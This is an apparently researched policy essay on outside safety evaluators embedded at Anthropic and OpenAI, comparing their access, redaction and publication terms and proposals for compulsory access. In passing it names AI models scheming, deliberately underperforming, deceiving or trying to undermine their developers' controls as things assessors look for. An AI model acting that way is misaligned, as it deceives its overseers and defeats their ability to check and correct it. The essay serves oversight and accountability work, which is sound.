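In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR was too small and too close to the company, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's reports since then don't look like the work of a captured evaluator. The objection about authority is harder to answer,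 because METR, unlike a bank examiner, can be dismissed by the company it examines.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's earlier contracts were much stricter. The contracts excerpted in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required an assessor to get written approval before publishing anything, and they treated the contract terms and the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI still gave some assessors access to raw reasoning so that they could look for scheming or deliberate underperformance.

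In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on announcements by the company and the assessors, some as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

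| Assessor | Question | Records | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, and would anyone notice? | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Two reports |
| Goodfire | What do models' internals show about problems in training? | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
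| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Samples of saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | After OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception? | Raw reasoning, past transcripts, selected tests and safety documents | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |

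Transluce has the clearest right to see the raw records behind exposed artifacts such as reasoning summaries. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at the company from early December, with access to raw reasoning from a handful of models and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It calls the arrangement "not comparable" to employee-like access.

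OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information from Transluce's report, and the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is absolute. If the most worrying behaviour appears in a model that OpenAI hasn't released, the public report can't describe it. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, so people other than the managers responsible for the models will read the findings. But the committee is part of the organisation under assessment.

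Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can redact evidence behind Apollo's conclusions if it is confidential, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect a reader's ability to judge its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's paper, calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential. As with METR's statement about redactions at Anthropic, readers learn that evidence is missing but not what it was.

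Apollo can also publish what an OpenAI employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule protects against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over information that doesn't appear in any log, such as whether a team ignored a warning. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report that it declined.

Critics focused on this control over conversations. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained that assessors can speak freely only to pre-approved staff and that none of them can read the company's Slack. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former technical contact for investigators of the Hugging Face attack, whom the company had fired, said Altman had overpromised and the company wanted to walk the promise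 back quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme fell short of the promise.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader on almost every point than OpenAI's arrangements with its assessors. Anthropic gives METR general access except to a few categories of material, while OpenAI's assessors start with a question and receive the records OpenAI thinks they need to answer it. An assessor with a fixed question can easily miss a problem nobody thought to ask about. METR's assignment at OpenAI is a partial exception, because METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

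OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the seven principles the company published in September. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about a model's past behavior, which publication can't make worse.

### Proposals to make access compulsory

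Either company could end its arrangement, and a rival can decline to start one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would remove this choice for leading AI developers. These developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

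Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. The charge has some basis, because Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and the staff to supervise them, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. But the duties would also apply to Anthropic, and it would lose the power to dismiss METR.

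Whether the law would favour Anthropic depends largely on who chose and paid the evaluators. Anthropic is directly funding an evaluation by the consulting firm Accenture. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or public money in the long run, but neither exists yet. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

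For intermediate artifacts, a law would also have to specify which records companies must keep. Even an evaluator with a legal right of access could not examine traces that the company had already deleted. In ChatGPT's case, a judge imposed the duty to preserve logs after a lawsuit had begun.

### Who could get the raw record

The table shows how the existing access routes apply to the news product. The middle columns separate the raw reasoning an auditor can obtain for test requests from records of what the product did for ordinary readers.

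| Route | Who can use it | Raw reasoning from tests | Records of readers' requests | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Probably, if a duty under the Act is at stake | Only if relevant to such a duty, and if they still exist | EU courts |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Vetted researchers | Unclear | Possibly, if the product belongs to a designated service | National regulator |
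| SB 53 | Nobody; the developer files a report | No | No | Not applicable |
| Lawsuit | The parties and their experts | If relevant | If relevant | Judge |
| Anthropic's agreement | Six METR staff | Probably | No, because they are customer data | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agreement with Transluce | Approved Transluce staff | Yes, for a few models | Not under the announced terms | OpenAI, after a possible appeal to its board committee |

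A journalist who merely suspects something about a publisher cannot use any of these routes. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of possible systems, from a few embedded evaluators with a great deal of access to many independent auditors with little. The companies' agreements are at the first end of that range, and METR works at both companies. If its methods missed a problem, both assessments could miss it.

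When there are many auditors, someone is more likely to ask an unexpected question. This is how outsiders discovered that DALL·E 3 rewrote politicians' names and that Grok searched for Musk, and they could publish everything they found. But they had to guess at causes that an employee could have looked up.

Even without new access, embedded assessors could help independent auditors by comparing raw traces with their summaries and publishing how often the summariser keeps a given kind of passage. Independent auditors need this rate to correct their own counts, and competitors could copy almost nothing from it. OpenAI's first assessments are unlikely to produce it, because they focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.
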